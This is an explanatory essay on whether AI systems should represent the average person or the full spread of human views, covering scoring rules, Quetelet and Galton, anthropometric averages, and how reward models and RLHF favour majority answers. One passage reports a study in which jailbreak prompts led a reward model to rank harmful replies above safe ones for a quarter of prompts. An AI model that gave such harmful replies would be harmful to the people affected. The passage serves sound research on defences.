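# Whether AI systems should model the average human or the full range of human variation

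## Averages, spreads and what AI systems learn about people

AI systems learn about people from what people write, choose and rate. People differ in their bodies, abilities, opinions and values, so developers must decide whether a system should reproduce one typical value, the most common answer, or the full range of answers and the share of people who hold each. They often make this choice unknowingly when they pick a training method. People far from the average have the most at stake. Researchers who want AI systems to preserve human disagreement call their field *pluralistic alignment*, where alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. Much of the theory they rely on comes from older work in statistics on how to summarize many values and what a summary loses.

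*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% wider access to education and job training, 15% a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. A chatbot asked the same question could name the minimum wage every time, or name each measure as often as respondents did, so that one user in ten would get the tax cut as the answer. It could also set out all four in a single reply, or ignore the survey and summarise the evidence on each. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the system should ideally reflect the range of views. They count a model that puts 99% of its probability on the minimum wage as a failure, though whether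 they are right depends on what the answer is for.

### One number for many people

A *distribution* is the full list of answers with the share of people who gave each one, here 55, 20, 15 and 10%. The *mode* is the most common answer, here the minimum wage. It is the only kind of average this survey has, because the answers have no order and can't be added together.

Numerical answers can be summarised in several ways. Suppose five people name the hourly minimum wage they would like, in dollars: 10, 10, 14, 16 and 50. The *mode*, the most common answer, is 10. The *median*, the middle value when the answers are in order, is 14. The *mean*, the sum divided by the number of people, is 20. Nobody asked for 20, and four of the five wanted less. The person at 50 is in the *tail*, the part of a distribution far from its centre, where few people are. *Variance* measures the spread as the average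 squared distance from the mean, which here is 230.4. Five people who all wanted 20 dollars would have the same mean but a variance of zero, so the mean alone doesn't show whether a group agrees.

The best single figure depends on how much each error matters. The table shows three guesses about the same five people, each scored in three ways.

| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Share of people missed |
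|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (mode) | 330.4 | 10.0 | 60% |
| 14 (median) | 266.4 | 9.2 | 80% |
| 20 (mean) | 230.4 | 12.0 | 100% |

Squared error counts a miss of 40 dollars sixteen times as heavily as a miss of 10, so the one person at 50 pulls the best guess far upward. Under absolute error, raising the guess by a dollar adds a dollar of error for everyone below it and removes a dollar of error for everyone above it. The best guess is where those two groups are the same size, and it stays at 14 whether the top answer is 50 or 5,000. If only the number of misses counts, the size of each miss makes no difference.

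A knowledgeable forecaster can score worse than an ignorant one when the error measure doesn't match the summary being reported, such as the mean or median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated a volatile asset price and three forecasters: a statistician who knew the process and forecast its true mean, an optimist who always forecast 5, and a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist scored slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The statistician did worse only because the forecasts were means, whereas medians minimise expected absolute error. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge but fitted the forecast to the measure, scored 0.86. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under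 fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes the same problem. Absolute error misranked forecasters who reported means but ranked them correctly once they reported medians.

*When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (Gneiting, 2017) shows that the popular practice of picking the mode, or most probable category, is the best general rule only if every mistake is equally bad. A doctor who thinks a headache is 90% likely to be harmless and 10% likely to be meningitis orders the test, because missing meningitis would be worse than testing unnecessarily.

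### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster can also report probabilities for every possible answer, and then the penalty has to apply to the whole report. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to meteorology and to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a penalty that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Write $S(P, y)$ for the penalty when the forecaster reports the distribution $P$ and the outcome is $y$, and $S(P, Q)$ for the average penalty when outcomes really follow $Q$. The scoring rule is *proper* if

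$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q)$$

for every $P$ and $Q$, so that no report beats the true one on average. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$, and then the true distribution is the only best report. One strictly proper rule is the *logarithmic score*, $-\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened.

In the survey, 55% of respondents chose the minimum wage, and the other three answers drew 20, 15 and 10%. A system that assigns these probabilities to a randomly chosen respondent's answer has an average logarithmic loss of 1.17, using natural logarithms, where lower is better. Assigning 25% to each answer, which takes no knowledge of the poll results, gives a loss of 1.39. Assigning 99% to the minimum wage and splitting the remaining 1% evenly gives 2.57. Accuracy favours the opposite approach, because a system that always names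 the minimum wage is right 55% of the time, while one that names each answer at its true frequency is right only 37.5% of the time. Grading by accuracy therefore rewards a system for ignoring the 45% of respondents who gave other answers, while logarithmic loss rewards it for representing them.

Propriety guarantees that no forecast has a better expected score than a perfect one, but no real model is perfect. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Choosing between proper rules therefore means deciding which errors matter. The logarithmic score grows without limit as the probability of an answer that somebody gives falls towards zero, so it heavily penalises a model that treats rare answers as nearly impossible. Brier's score for a yes-or-no outcome, the squared gap between the stated probability and what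 happened, can never exceed 1.

### How a language model gets its probabilities

A language model is a probability distribution over answers. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Software usually generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. If the inequality question comes with four lettered options, a researcher with access to the model's internals can read the probability of each letter and compare the four numbers with the poll results.

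Most of those probabilities come from *pretraining*. Developers run the model over a huge amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust it to give the actual next token a higher probability. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over the text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This is the logarithmic score again, and *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) explains that optimising a strictly proper score drives the model's distribution towards the true one. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) treats the other strictly proper rules as possible training criteria too. But the true distribution here is that of the text, which represents people unevenly. People are weighted by how much they write, so someone who never writes is represented only through what others have written. Pretraining produces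 a *base model*, which continues documents and makes a poor assistant. When Lambert gives a large base model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia.

Developers next train the model on sample questions with good replies, using the same next-token loss, and then turn to human judgement. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons developers fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any reply a single score $r$. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ is

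$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Only the gap between two replies' scores matters. The gap is zero if judges split evenly and about 1.1 if three-quarters of them prefer one reply. Because the reward model gives each reply one score for everybody, the gap is the same whether a quarter of judges hold different values or all judges waver and pick the other reply a quarter of the time.

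*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses those scores to change the language model. The model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Slocum and colleagues write the goal as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{ref}$ is the *reference model*, usually a saved copy from before this stage. The term $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Nothing in the reward term asks for a match with the spread of human answers: with $\beta$ at zero, the best model would give the top-scoring reply every time. Even with the penalty in place the optimum leans heavily towards the majority's preference, as Slocum and colleagues prove.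 A popular alternative, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), pursues the same goal straight from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer *post-training* process. Lambert lists beside it the fine-tuning on sample replies and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

### Predicting, answering and deciding

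Disputes about averages and spreads in AI often treat three tasks as one: predicting what people think or do, answering a user, and choosing an action that affects many people. The same result can be good for one task and bad for another.

The target is clearest when the purpose is prediction. A social scientist who uses a language model in place of survey respondents wants it to reproduce the actual distribution of answers, including errors and prejudices. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested whether the training that makes a model a better assistant also makes it a better predictor. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its post-trained counterpart, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation and in repeated games such as the Prisoner's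 Dilemma. For each decision, they read the probabilities of the possible choices directly from the model. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Explicitly asking the models to predict what a human would do did not help the post-trained models. With that prompt, the base model predicted better in 105 bargaining and negotiation comparisons, and the post-trained model in 3.

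The result reversed when the games had no history. Post-trained models predicted better by about four to one on games that people played only once and by about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also predicted better in the opening round of the longer games. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to the *Nash equilibrium*, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, and people's choices followed that equilibrium fairly well. Over many rounds, people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models towards behaviour that people endorse and away from behaviour that they exhibit, which fits both results. However, they measured correlation, which can be high when a model gives higher probabilities where people more often said yes, even if those probabilities don't match the share of people who said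 yes.

A predictor also needs a *reference population*, the people whose answers its predictions should match. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of what goes wrong without one. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still correctly predicts 50% overall, but its prediction for each group is wrong by 60 percentage points.

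Someone who asks a chatbot how to reduce inequality is usually not asking for a prediction of public opinion. Suppose a poll found the public split among four measures. A chatbot that picked one at random in proportion to the poll would match the population across a million conversations, but each user would see only one measure and not the other three. Predicting opinion and assisting a user differ even more on questions of fact. If a fifth of the public wrongly believed that their country had no minimum wage, a good predictor would reproduce the error a fifth of the time, while a good assistant would never do so.

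Anthropic and OpenAI do not, in their published rules, tell their assistants to match poll results. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, calls for balanced information on political questions and for several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. It suggests imagining a thousand different users sending the same message, because Claude's replies are "more like policies than individual choices", and it warns that nudging so many people could make their views more alike. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. It adds that greater intelligence will not settle which trade-offs a model should make between values, since on many questions no answer is acceptable to everyone. Both documents describe intended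 behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet its aims. The documents also leave room for very different replies to the inequality question; Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three objectives for representing disagreement.

Some decisions allow only one outcome, as when a legislature must set a single minimum wage. Wu and Bodhwani accept that pooling people's judgements into one can be useful when a system must finally choose an action, but they insist that finding one broadly acceptable response is a separate task from representing the range of preferences. Decision theory, as Gneiting describes it, separates a probability distribution over what may happen from a *loss function*, which gives the monetary or societal loss from each action in each case. The best action has the lowest expected loss.

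If the aim is to set a wage close to what each of the five people from earlier prefers, the best choice is 20 dollars if large gaps count for much more than small ones, 14 if every dollar counts equally, and 10 if all that matters is how many people get exactly what they asked for. Neither a more accurate survey nor a model that predicts all five answers perfectly would settle which to use, because someone still has to judge how bad it is to leave the person at 50 so far from the result. The measures in the inequality survey conflict less. A government can raise the minimum wage and pay for job training in the same budget, in which case the 20% need not lose to the 55%.

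## The average person and the normal curve

The person who wanted a minimum wage of 50 dollars was far from the other four, but that didn't make the answer a mistake. An influential nineteenth-century theory, however, did treat distance from the average as a mistake. Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer and statistician, applied the mathematics of measurement error to human beings. His theory centred on *l'homme moyen*, the average man.

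### An ideal made out of errors

Astronomers who measure the position of one star many times get slightly different answers. Small errors outnumber large ones and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the mean of many readings is usually a better estimate than any single reading. *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015) describes how Quetelet applied this reasoning to people in 1835. Human measurements also clustered around a middle value, so he attributed the mean to a constant cause and the spread to "accidental causes" that cancel out in large numbers. He at first regarded the average man as a fiction, but later treated the average man as a real type that represents a tribe, a nation or all of humanity, and as the most moral, most intelligent and most beautiful of its members. *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science 1796–1874*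 (Donnelly, 2016) quotes him calling the average man "a kind of beauty" and any departure from that model "deformity and disease". Critics at the time derided the idea.

The analogy fails because a star has one position, and the errors belong to the observers. If one man is 165 centimetres tall and another is 185, neither height is an error, and their mean of 175 implies nothing about how tall either should be. The vocabulary makes it easy to mistake the average for an ideal. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, points out that "normal" and "standard" can each mean either the usual or the ideal. One of his examples is an 1875 geology paper whose author took the bell curve as the standard outline of a hill and treated any shortfall in a real hill as evidence of erosion.

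Quetelet's reasoning was stronger when he dealt with totals. Crimes recurred in such steady numbers that he thought one could predict how many people would commit murder or forgery the next year, much as one predicts births and deaths. Such forecasts don't require an average criminal, but Quetelet also gave the average man a slight disposition to crime that only people far from the average act on. The sociologist Émile Durkheim objected, as Jahoda recounts, that suicide is so rare that any one person's probability is close to zero, and that individual dispositions vary too much to explain steady national rates. Because he believed in types, Quetelet also saw little need for large samples. Late in life he decided that ten people were generally enough to establish a type, and one of his tables compares a single Chinese man and a single Chinese woman with one Belgian of each sex.

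Francis Galton (1822–1911), an English scientist, was more interested in variation than in the average. In *Natural Inheritance* (1889), he complained that statisticians who stop at averages are dull to variety. He compared them to a man from a flat English county who wanted Switzerland's mountains thrown into its lakes to get rid of two nuisances at once. He wrote that an average is "but a solitary fact", and that adding one more fact gives the whole distribution. This is mathematically correct for a normal distribution, because two numbers, such as the mean and standard deviation, determine the entire curve.

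Galton had already assumed that mental ability follows the normal curve. He argued in 1869 that if height follows the curve, so does the size of the brain, and from there mental capacity follows "by a step on which no physiologist will hesitate". He checked the idea against examination marks and found a good fit. He then divided ability into seven equally spaced grades and used the curve to calculate how many people per million belonged in each. He had no numerical data for his ranking of races. He assumed that the grades were equally far apart in every race and placed Black people at least two grades below white people, based on a few famous names and travellers' anecdotes.

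This work was closely tied to eugenics, the project of improving humanity by selective breeding, which Galton named. According to *Making Psychology “Count”*, he took from Darwin the idea that people could be bred for intelligence and character as animals are bred for strength. In a 1901 lecture that he included in *Essays in Eugenics* (1909), he presented the "possible improvement of the human race" as a further chapter to his earlier books on heredity. Quetelet had treated the average as the ideal, but Galton called people near the average mediocre and placed the ideal in the upper tail. His example shows that someone can closely study the full range of human variation and still treat much of it as a defect.

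### Why small causes add up to a bell curve

The *normal distribution*, or bell curve, has the density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\; e^{-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the variance. The share of people between any two values is the area under the curve between them. Because the exponent contains the squared distance from the mean, the curve is symmetrical, and it falls gently near the middle and then very steeply. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. The mean, the median and the mode coincide, so the choice between them, which moved the minimum wage from 10 dollars to 20 in the earlier example, makes no difference here.

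Suppose that height depended on four independent causes, each equally likely to add or subtract one centimetre. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, one gives +4, four give +2, six give zero, four give −2 and one gives −4. Totals near zero are common because more combinations produce them. With 100 such causes, the total could reach a metre in either direction, but only if every cause acted in the same direction, and the chance of that is about one in $10^{30}$ for each extreme. About 96% of totals stay within 20 centimetres of zero. The variances of independent causes add up, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of causes, and for 100 causes it is 10 centimetres.

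The *central limit theorem* generalises the example. A sum of many independent causes approaches the normal curve whatever the distribution of each cause, as long as each has a finite variance and no small group of them dominates the sum. Adult height within one sex is close to normally distributed. *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) gives the mean height of US Air Force flying personnel as 175.5 centimetres and the standard deviation as 6.2. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation puts the middle 90% of men between 165.3 and 185.7 centimetres. Daniels reports a range of 165.1 to 185.4 centimetres (5 feet 5 inches to 6 feet 1 inch) for the middle 90%.

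The normal curve's good fit for height doesn't show that it fits anything else. *The Myth of the Bell Curve* repeats a remark made to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, that experimenters believe in the curve because they think it is a theorem, and mathematicians because they think it is an experimental fact. The theorem holds only under certain conditions, and researchers have to check whether each human trait meets them.

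### Nobody is average in ten ways

Even where the curve fits each trait well, a person who is average in all of them can be almost impossible to find. Daniels, an Air Force lieutenant, looked for one among 4,063 airmen. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes, and wrote that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given much the same result. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he fell within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, with the limits rounded to whole centimetres. This was a generous rule, with a band four centimetres wide for height, and it admitted between a quarter and a third of the men on most measurements. Daniels then applied the measurements one after another, each time dropping everyone who fell outside the band.

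The third column of the table shows how many men remained after each step. The last column shows how many would have remained if the measurements had been independent, calculated by multiplying the shares together.

| Measurement | Men in the average band | Men left | Men left if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
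| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Vertical trunk circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6.0 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.69 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

(The neck figure is high because rounding to whole centimetres widened a narrow band considerably.)

If the ten measurements were independent, the share of men who are average on all of them would be the product of the ten separate shares, about 2.8 in a million. The expected number among 4,063 men would be 0.01, and a sample would need about 354,000 men for the expected number to reach one. But the measurements are correlated. A man with a long torso, for example, is also more likely to have long legs. Two men were average on the first nine measurements, over 40 times as many as independence predicts,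 but neither was average on the tenth. Daniels then looked at 100 further measurements of one of the two. Only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population, while 29 were below it and 9 above.

Daniels admitted that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary, and that some men would have qualified under a wider one. He still wanted designers to use data, and advised them to design for a range. A doorway as high as the average man makes taller men stoop, while one built for a man of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95% through upright. But the same multiplication applies to ranges. A garment that fits the middle 90% of people on each of ten independent measurements fits only 35% of them on all ten. To fit half the population on all ten, it must fit 93% on each.

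Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise on newer data with a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US military personnel fell within the band on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians did. All three were men, and the last women dropped out at about the sixth measurement. About two-thirds of the military sample was male, which pulled the pooled averages towards men's bodies. The paper's estimate that 387 million people worldwide might count as average is an arithmetic error, since 0.049% of 7.9 billion is 3.9 million.

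### More traits, fewer typical people

When enough traits are considered, most people are unusual in at least one. Suppose a person has 15 independent, normally distributed traits, and a value is unusual if it lies more than two standard deviations from the mean. On each trait, 95.45% of people are within that limit, but only $0.9545^{15}$, or 49.7%, are within it on all 15. A system that works only for people within the limit on every trait would therefore fail about half the population, even though less than 5% fall outside it on each trait.

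Distance from the average person behaves in an even less intuitive way. Let $z_i$ be the number of standard deviations by which someone differs from the mean on trait $i$. The distance over 100 traits is

$$D = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_{100}^2}.$$

Each $z_i^2$ averages 1, so $D^2$ averages 100 and a typical distance is about 10. If the traits are independent, 95% of people are between 8.6 and 11.4 standard deviations from the centre, and fewer than one in a trillion are within 5. The density is highest at the centre, where the average person would be, but the region around it has very little volume. In 100 dimensions, doubling the radius of a region multiplies its volume by $2^{100}$, and this growth outweighs the fall in density until the distance reaches about 10.

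Correlation between traits makes the average person less rare. If all 100 traits were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single trait, and 24% of people would lie within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean on every one. Human traits fall between independence and perfect correlation, so how rare the average person is depends on how many roughly independent ways people differ.

The same arithmetic applies to opinions as to chest and sleeve measurements. If 55% of people give the majority answer to each of 20 unrelated questions, about one person in 156,000 gives the majority answer to all 20. With majorities of 80%, about one in 87 does. Opinions tend to be correlated, which makes these proportions larger, but a chatbot that gave the majority view on every question could easily express a combination of views that hardly anybody holds.

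### Traits that don't follow the curve

The calculations above assumed that each separate trait follows a normal curve. Micceri (1989), in *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures*, examined 440 large sets of scores from achievement and psychological tests, and all 440 differed significantly from normal. That alone proves little, because even a trivial departure is statistically significant in a large enough sample. The kinds of departure Micceri found are more informative, and they included strong asymmetry, several peaks in one distribution, and modes that didn't lie between the mean and the median. Some tails were as light as those of a uniform distribution, which has no values beyond its limits, and others were as heavy as those of a double exponential, which has a sharp peak and many extreme values.

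Causes that multiply are a common source of asymmetry. If ten independent events are each equally likely to raise a person's income by a quarter or cut it by a fifth, someone with five of each ends where they started, because $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$. Ten good events multiply income by 9.3, and ten bad ones divide it by 9.3. If the median is 30,000 dollars, the luckiest people gain almost 250,000 and the unluckiest lose less than 27,000. The mean is 28% above the median, and 62% of people are below it. With many such events, the logarithm of income becomes normal and income becomes *log-normal*, with a long right tail. Limpert and Stahel suggest in *Life is log-normal!* that this model helps to describe personal income and the age at which people marry.

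The dispute over performance at work has lasted longer. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, compared the output of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes with two curves, the normal and the *power law*. Under a power law, the density is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$, so doubling $x$ always divides the density by the same factor. If $\alpha$ is 3 or less, the variance is infinite, and one extra star performer can shift the mean of a large sample. The power law fit better in 186 of 198 samples. Among researchers, whose output was measured by articles in leading journals, 65.8% were below the mean and the top 5% produced 26% of the total. Under a normal curve, a researcher at the 99.86th percentile, three standard deviations above the mean, would have published 6 more articles than the median researcher, but the actual difference was 25.

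O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings because employers had often forced them into a bell shape, in some cases by telling managers to grade on a curve. Researchers also sometimes dropped or adjusted the figures of an employee who sold far more than everyone else, because they assumed the data must be wrong. An AI system trained on such records would learn a normal distribution of performance that employers and researchers had imposed on the data.

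In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) argue that many of the large departures from the normal curve come from how people measured performance. They say a sound measure combines many behaviours over a fixed period, compares similar jobs and includes the full range of performers. The researcher samples don't meet the last condition because they include only people who had published at least one article in a leading journal. In data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and simulations, they found that measures closer to their criteria fitted a normal curve better than a skewed one.

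The other correction came partly from Aguinis himself. Even when data fit a power law better than a normal curve, a third curve may fit better still. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017), in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, tested seven curves on 229 samples. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was probably a distribution with an exponential tail, where very high values are much rarer than under a pure power law. They attribute this shape to people accumulating results at different steady rates.

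The two camps are partly measuring different things. Beck and colleagues study behaviour on the job, while Joo and colleagues study cumulative results. Small differences in behaviour can grow into large differences in results over a career, so both could be right. Anyone building a model of people therefore has no single distribution of "performance" to copy, and the measure they choose strongly affects who looks exceptional.

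### Two camps, and answers without an order

Even a skewed trait has a range near the middle where many people fall, but values may not. Suppose that, on a left-right scale for some issue, half of people cluster around −2 and half around +2, and that each cluster is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean is zero, but only about 0.1% of people are within half a unit of it, because that is at least three standard deviations from the center of either cluster.

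A single bell curve fitted to the same population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 0.5^2} = 2.06$. This curve puts 19% of people within half a unit of the centre, about 140 times too many. It also puts 4.6% beyond ±4.12, where there are really about 0.001%. It therefore fills the empty space between the camps with moderates and adds a fringe of extremists. A better scoring rule doesn't fix this, because this curve already has the best expected logarithmic score of any normal curve. A developer who restricts a model to one bell curve and trains it perfectly will get this curve. The model must be able to represent two peaks before a proper score can reward it for doing so.

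The median is not a safe alternative to the mean. If one person in twenty moves from the left camp to the right, making the split 45 to 55, the mean shifts from 0 to 0.2 but the median jumps from 0 to 1.33. A small shift in opinion, or a slightly skewed sample, would therefore move a system that reports the median most of the way from neutral to one side. These camps are hypothetical, and how cleanly real opinions divide varies by issue. But the mean and standard deviation alone can't show whether opinion has split, because a single group and two opposed groups can have the same values for both.

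Many values have no order, including religions and the four measures in the inequality survey. Software will still average them if someone codes the answers as numbers. If the measures are coded 1 to 4 from most to least popular, the mean is 1.8, which is closest to the code for education and training. An equally legitimate coding is 1 for the minimum wage, 2 for tax cuts, 3 for basic income and 4 for education. The mean is then exactly 2, so the "average" respondent wants tax cuts, the least popular answer.

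For such answers, only the shares and statistics computed from them alone are meaningful. These include the mode and the probability that two randomly chosen people disagree, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares, or 62.5% in this survey. This probability does not depend on how the answers are ordered or coded, and it can measure spread where variance is undefined.

### Small errors in the spread are large errors in the tails

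Even when a trait is normally distributed, a model can match its average exactly and still be badly wrong about people at the edges. The table shows how many people per million lie above a given point when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.9, 1 or 1.1.

| Above | Standard deviation 0.9 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 133,000 | 159,000 | 182,000 |
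| +2 | 13,100 | 22,800 | 34,500 |
| +3 | 429 | 1,350 | 3,193 |
| +4 | 4 | 32 | 138 |

On a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, raising the standard deviation by a tenth adds about 14% to the number of people above +1, but multiplies the number above +3 by 2.4 and the number above +4 by more than 4. A model would leave out about two-thirds of the people above +3 if it reproduced nine-tenths of the true standard deviation, which might pass for a good imitation of human variety. Raising the mean by 0.1 has a smaller effect, multiplying the number above +3 by about 1.4.

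The shape of the curve can matter more than its mean or standard deviation. A double exponential with the same mean and standard deviation as the normal curve has about 7,200 people per million more than three standard deviations above the mean, over five times as many as the normal curve. Beyond four standard deviations, it has about 55 times as many. Micceri found tails this heavy in ordinary test scores.

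Surveys are poor at catching such mistakes. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates the mean of a normally distributed trait to within about 0.06 standard deviations 95% of the time. The same sample should contain only one or two people more than 3 standard deviations above the mean, and about a quarter of the time it will contain none. A developer could check a model against that survey and find the average almost exactly right, but have very little evidence about the people in the tail, who are harmed if the model is wrong about them.

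## How preference training favours the majority answer

Pretraining can give a language model a reasonably accurate representation of how opinions vary, which the model can then lose when it is trained on people's preferences. Preference training has two steps that discard different information, though it is often described simply as averaging over raters. Fitting the reward model combines everyone's choices into one score per reply, which discards information about how strongly each person cares. Optimising the language model against that score can then eliminate the minority's answer altogether, because the model learns to give the majority's answer almost every time, even if only slightly more raters prefer it.

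### What pooled comparisons measure

The Bradley-Terry formula, which links two replies' scores to the probability $p$ that a rater prefers A to B, can also be written as

$$p = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

Developers fit the answers' scores by minimising the logarithmic loss on raters' choices. That loss is strictly proper, so if a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer to another, then with enough data the first answer's score exceeds the second's by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the gap that reproduces the raters' split.

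Suppose 60% of raters value reply A at 1 and reply B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 5. If all raters pick the reply they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons and its score is higher by $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. But B has the higher mean utility, or average value across all raters, at 2 compared with 0.6 for A. The score gap would still be 0.41 if the minority valued B at 5,000, because a comparison records only which reply a rater chose.

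Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank replies by mean utility, even with unlimited data. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to pay for college.

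If developers draw pairs of replies uniformly at random and have unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks replies by their *Borda counts*, the scores used in a well-known voting rule. A reply's Borda count here is the share of raters who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the alternatives.

The Borda winner is always the majority's choice when there are two replies, but not always when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters rank the replies A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to each rival by 60% of raters. B is preferred to A by 40% and to C by everyone, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although 60% of raters rank A first. Without C, A would win, so the choice of replies to show raters can change which one scores highest.

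The Borda count reflects the strength of people's preferences only through rank. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reply's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's rankings. A person's favourite reply gets the top percentile from that person, whether it is slightly better than the others or life-changing. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they would in an average of how much each person values the reply.

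Pooling works much better when the ways people differ from the mean are unrelated to which reply they are judging. If those differences are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every reply, such as a normal curve, the reward model ranks replies by mean utility. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because the people who differ from the mean do so for a reason connected with that reply.

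The 60/40 example also assumes that raters always pick the option they prefer. If each rater instead chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own utilities as scores, the mild majority would pick A only 73% of the time and the minority would pick B more than 99% of the time. B would then win 56% of all comparisons. The choices would therefore carry some information about how strong raters' preferences are, but not enough to solve the problem. With a 70/30 split and the same utilities, A wins 51% of comparisons even though B's mean utility is still more than twice A's.

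Mean utility isn't obviously the right target either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A system that asked people how much they cared would also give them a reason to exaggerate. Under a Borda count, too, raters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Any method of averaging people's values also raises the question of whether one person's 5 can be compared with another's 1.

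A reward model can be trained to record disagreement between raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single number. They used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and left out which instruction each rater had followed. They then tested the model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Ranking replies by the bottom 1% of their score distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This rule comes close to giving objectors a veto, which is more appropriate for dangerous requests than for questions about tax.

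### From a small lead to near-certainty

The reward model still contains the split between two replies, since a gap of 0.41 means 60/40. The language model loses it in the next step. Written out for a single prompt, the RLHF objective of expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)},$$

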